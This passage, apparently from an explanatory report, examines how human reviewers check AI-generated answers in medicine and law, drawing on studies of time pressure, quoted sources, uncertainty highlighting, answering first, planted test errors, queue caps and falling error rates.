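| Advice first, timer | 59% | 41 s | 74% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 36% | 79 s | 79% |
| Own answer first, timer | 44% | 55 s | 76% |

When the advice came first, the timers nearly halved the time per puzzle and cut the detection rate from 59 to 41 percent. If the same happened to the reviewer in the example, the number of wrong answers they ticked would rise from about 20 to about 30. Overall accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points, so a manager who watched speed and average quality might think the timers had worked.

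The first experiment, with 159 people, found no significant rise in overreliance. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and those who had experienced the time pressure kept working fast after it stopped. A reviewer might also keep working fast after a hectic shift, even when few answers are waiting.

The best evidence on experts concerns images. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a 10-second countdown. In about 7 percent of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the right side of a clinically important threshold when working alone switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. This rate was the same with and without the countdown,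 at 19 out of 280 estimates each.

The countdown made the experts rely more on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it, they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. When the AI led them across the threshold, their estimates were off by 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. There were only 19 such cases in each condition, so the difference may be due to chance. The 7 percent is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it is a poor measure of how many of the AI's errors the experts would have caught. The AI was an image detector, and its help made the estimates more accurate on average.

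High stakes don't necessarily make people more careful. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points and made people less willing to admit they didn't know. Raising the stakes didn't significantly change the loss of accuracy. CataractBot had no button for doctors who were unsure about an answer. Adding one would at least let them pass the answer to someone else without approving it.

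### Source passages beside the claims

Showing the supporting passage next to each claim on the review screen might help reviewers catch more errors without taking much longer, since they wouldn't have to search for it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, where 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answers.

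The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Of 736 decisions, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Most of the harm occurred when sources appeared to support a wrong answer from the AI. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to back the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the supportive sources weren't randomly assigned. A subtle error may be more likely both to persuade a physician and to make a source look relevant. The AI was Llama 4 Scout, an older open model. A better model would make fewer such errors, but they might not be easier to spot. The answers were also multiple-choice, so physicians never had to notice an omission.

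Explanations don't always help reviewers catch an AI's errors, and can make them miss more. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), showing educators the AI's reasoning for tutoring decisions led them to accept more of its correct suggestions but reject fewer of its wrong ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

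A quoted passage can lengthen or shorten the check, depending on what it replaces. Reading an extra 100 words takes about 25 seconds, which would more than double the 21 seconds that the ophthalmologists spent on a draft they accepted. The tenant's lawyer needs six minutes per court decision, and a quoted paragraph could save most of that time. But the paragraph can be genuine and relevant even if a later court has overturned the decision. The lawyer still has to look for a later ruling, and a convincing quotation makes it tempting to skip that search.

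### Highlighted uncertainty

Software can also highlight the answers or sentences where the model's confidence appears lowest. Reviewers then spend more time on the likeliest errors and less on everything else. None of the experiments above tested this, so any estimate of its effect on error detection rests on calculation and guesswork.

Suppose the software highlights 200 of the 1,000 answers, including 30 of the 50 wrong ones. The reviewer spends a minute on each highlighted answer and catches 80 percent of the errors there, or 24. The reviewer spends 11 seconds on each of the other 800 and catches 30 percent of the errors there, or 6. The total is 30 errors, the same 60 percent as before, and the work takes almost the same time as spending 21 seconds on every answer. With these figures, highlighting helps only if the software highlights more than 60 percent of the errors.

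Errors that a highlighter misses become harder to catch, because the lack of a highlight reassures readers. For example, a highlighter based on how often a model's answers agree would not mark the medical exam questions that Saketos and colleagues' models consistently got wrong.

### The reviewer's own answer first

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's are less likely to switch to the AI's. In the alien puzzles, asking people to answer first reduced the share of wrong advice they followed under time pressure from 59 to 44 percent. They took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and the share of correct answers barely changed. In an exploratory analysis, the benefit was larger for people who tended to rely too much on the AI. Their accuracy on hard puzzles rose from 55 to 70 percent when they answered before seeing the advice.

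Whether the AI's advice comes before or after the reader's own judgment seems to matter less for doctors making diagnoses. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved diagnostic performance both as a first and as a second opinion.

Very short deadlines may reverse the benefit of starting without AI. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision. Those who began alone wrote better essays than those who had an LLM from the start when they had 30 minutes, but worse essays when they had 10. Writing an essay isn't the same as checking an answer, but a reviewer who has 20 seconds and must start without the bot's answer may run out of time before reading it.

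At the eye hospital, writing a full answer (52 seconds) and then reading the bot's (21 seconds) would take more than three times as long as reading alone. A quicker version would ask only for the fact the answer depends on. Before seeing the draft on hair washing, the doctor would type the number of days to wait. The doctor who left "one week" uncorrected would have typed 14, and the software could have flagged the difference.

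This would also raise the false alarm rate, since doctors who prefer 10 days would reject an acceptable answer of two weeks. The reviewer's own answer may be the wrong one. In the ophthalmologists' study, answers written from scratch were rated harmful most often.

### Planted test errors

A service can routinely slip a few answers with known errors into the review queue, as Biro and colleagues did once. Reviewers who expect tests have a reason to stay alert, and the results give the service a detection rate, which it can't get by counting ticks. The service also needs that rate to interpret its random audits. If auditors catch only 60 percent of errors, a true error rate of 2 percent will appear to be 1.2 percent.

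Such tests have not been shown to make reviewers more careful. The nearest evidence comes from interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), where people said they checked AI output less when they were in a hurry. One participant began checking more after catching an AI citing an article that didn't exist, an experience they said "snapped me out of it." That error was real, not part of a test, and a single recollection doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

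Adding one answer with a planted error for every 50 ordinary answers would increase the reviewers' workload by 2 percent, but it would measure their detection rates slowly. A reviewer would have to check 2,000 ordinary answers to encounter 40 planted errors. If the reviewer caught 24 of those 40, their true detection rate would probably be between 45 and 74 percent.

Testing reviewers with planted errors can overstate how well they catch real ones if the planted errors are easier to find. Wrong numbers are easy to invent, but it takes an expert to write an answer that omits a necessary warning. A service that plants only wrong numbers won't learn whether its reviewers catch omissions. The service must also keep planted errors from reaching patients. The safest way is to plant them only in answers to invented questions, though reviewers may learn to recognise those questions.

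### Limits on the queue

The remaining remedy is to give reviewers fewer answers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues for limiting AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, because even a motivated reviewer can judge only a limited amount. This argument is theoretical, and the alien puzzles support it only indirectly. People without timers took 35 seconds longer per puzzle and followed wrong advice less often.

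Suppose 120 answers arrive in an hour and 6 are wrong. A reviewer who tries to check them all has 30 seconds for each. At that pace reviewers catch about 40 percent of errors, or 2.4 on average. If the service caps the queue at 60 answers, the reviewer has a minute for each and catches 60 percent of the errors in the queue. But the queue contains only 3 errors on average, so the reviewer catches 1.8.

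The cap therefore lowers the number of errors caught. It also makes the tick more reliable, because only 1.2 wrong answers get one instead of 3.6. The other 3 errors are among the 60 answers that nobody checked. The cap probably protects people better if the service withholds those answers or labels them clearly, but it leaves users worse off if the service sends them out looking like the rest. A cap also makes a service's figures look good, since the average wait and the detection rate both leave out the answers that never entered the queue. Ranking answers by expected harm before applying the cap would keep the most dangerous ones in the queue.

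### When errors become rare

As models improve, human review may still be needed, but it prevents fewer errors per hour. Suppose an older model gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000 and a newer one gives 5. Checking all 1,000 answers at 21 seconds each takes nearly six hours. If reviewers detect 60 percent of the errors, they prevent 30 with the older model, or one every 12 minutes, and 3 with the newer model, or one every two hours.

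Reviewers can miss many errors even when errors are not rare. The doctors studied by Biro and colleagues missed two thirds of them, although 4 of the 18 drafts contained errors. The usual explanation for such misses is that people are bad at finding rare things, and Biro and colleagues offer a similar one, since most of the drafts were fine. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on human monitoring, in which detection falls as the signal becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. *Flow-by-Flow* concludes that checking highly accurate output can therefore become more expensive, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves. No one has measured how much worse reviewers of chat answers do when only one in 200 is wrong.

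The reply shows that a bored reviewer's approval is weak evidence that an answer is correct, but it doesn't justify reviewing every answer. If the detection rate falls from 60 to 30 percent, the reviewer prevents only one error every four hours, which weakens the case for checking each answer. Review remains worthwhile where a single error can do serious harm. Four hours of a doctor's time is well spent if it stops a child with ketoacidosis from staying at home, but not if it only corrects an answer about the hospital's parking charges.

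Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose 4 of the 5 wrong answers are among 100 about drug doses, and the fifth is among the other 900. A reviewer who checks only the dose answers meets an error every 25 answers instead of every 200. In the same six hours, the reviewer can spend three and a half minutes on each answer instead of 21 seconds, which is long enough to open the patient's file. The fifth error still goes out, but it isn't marked as checked.
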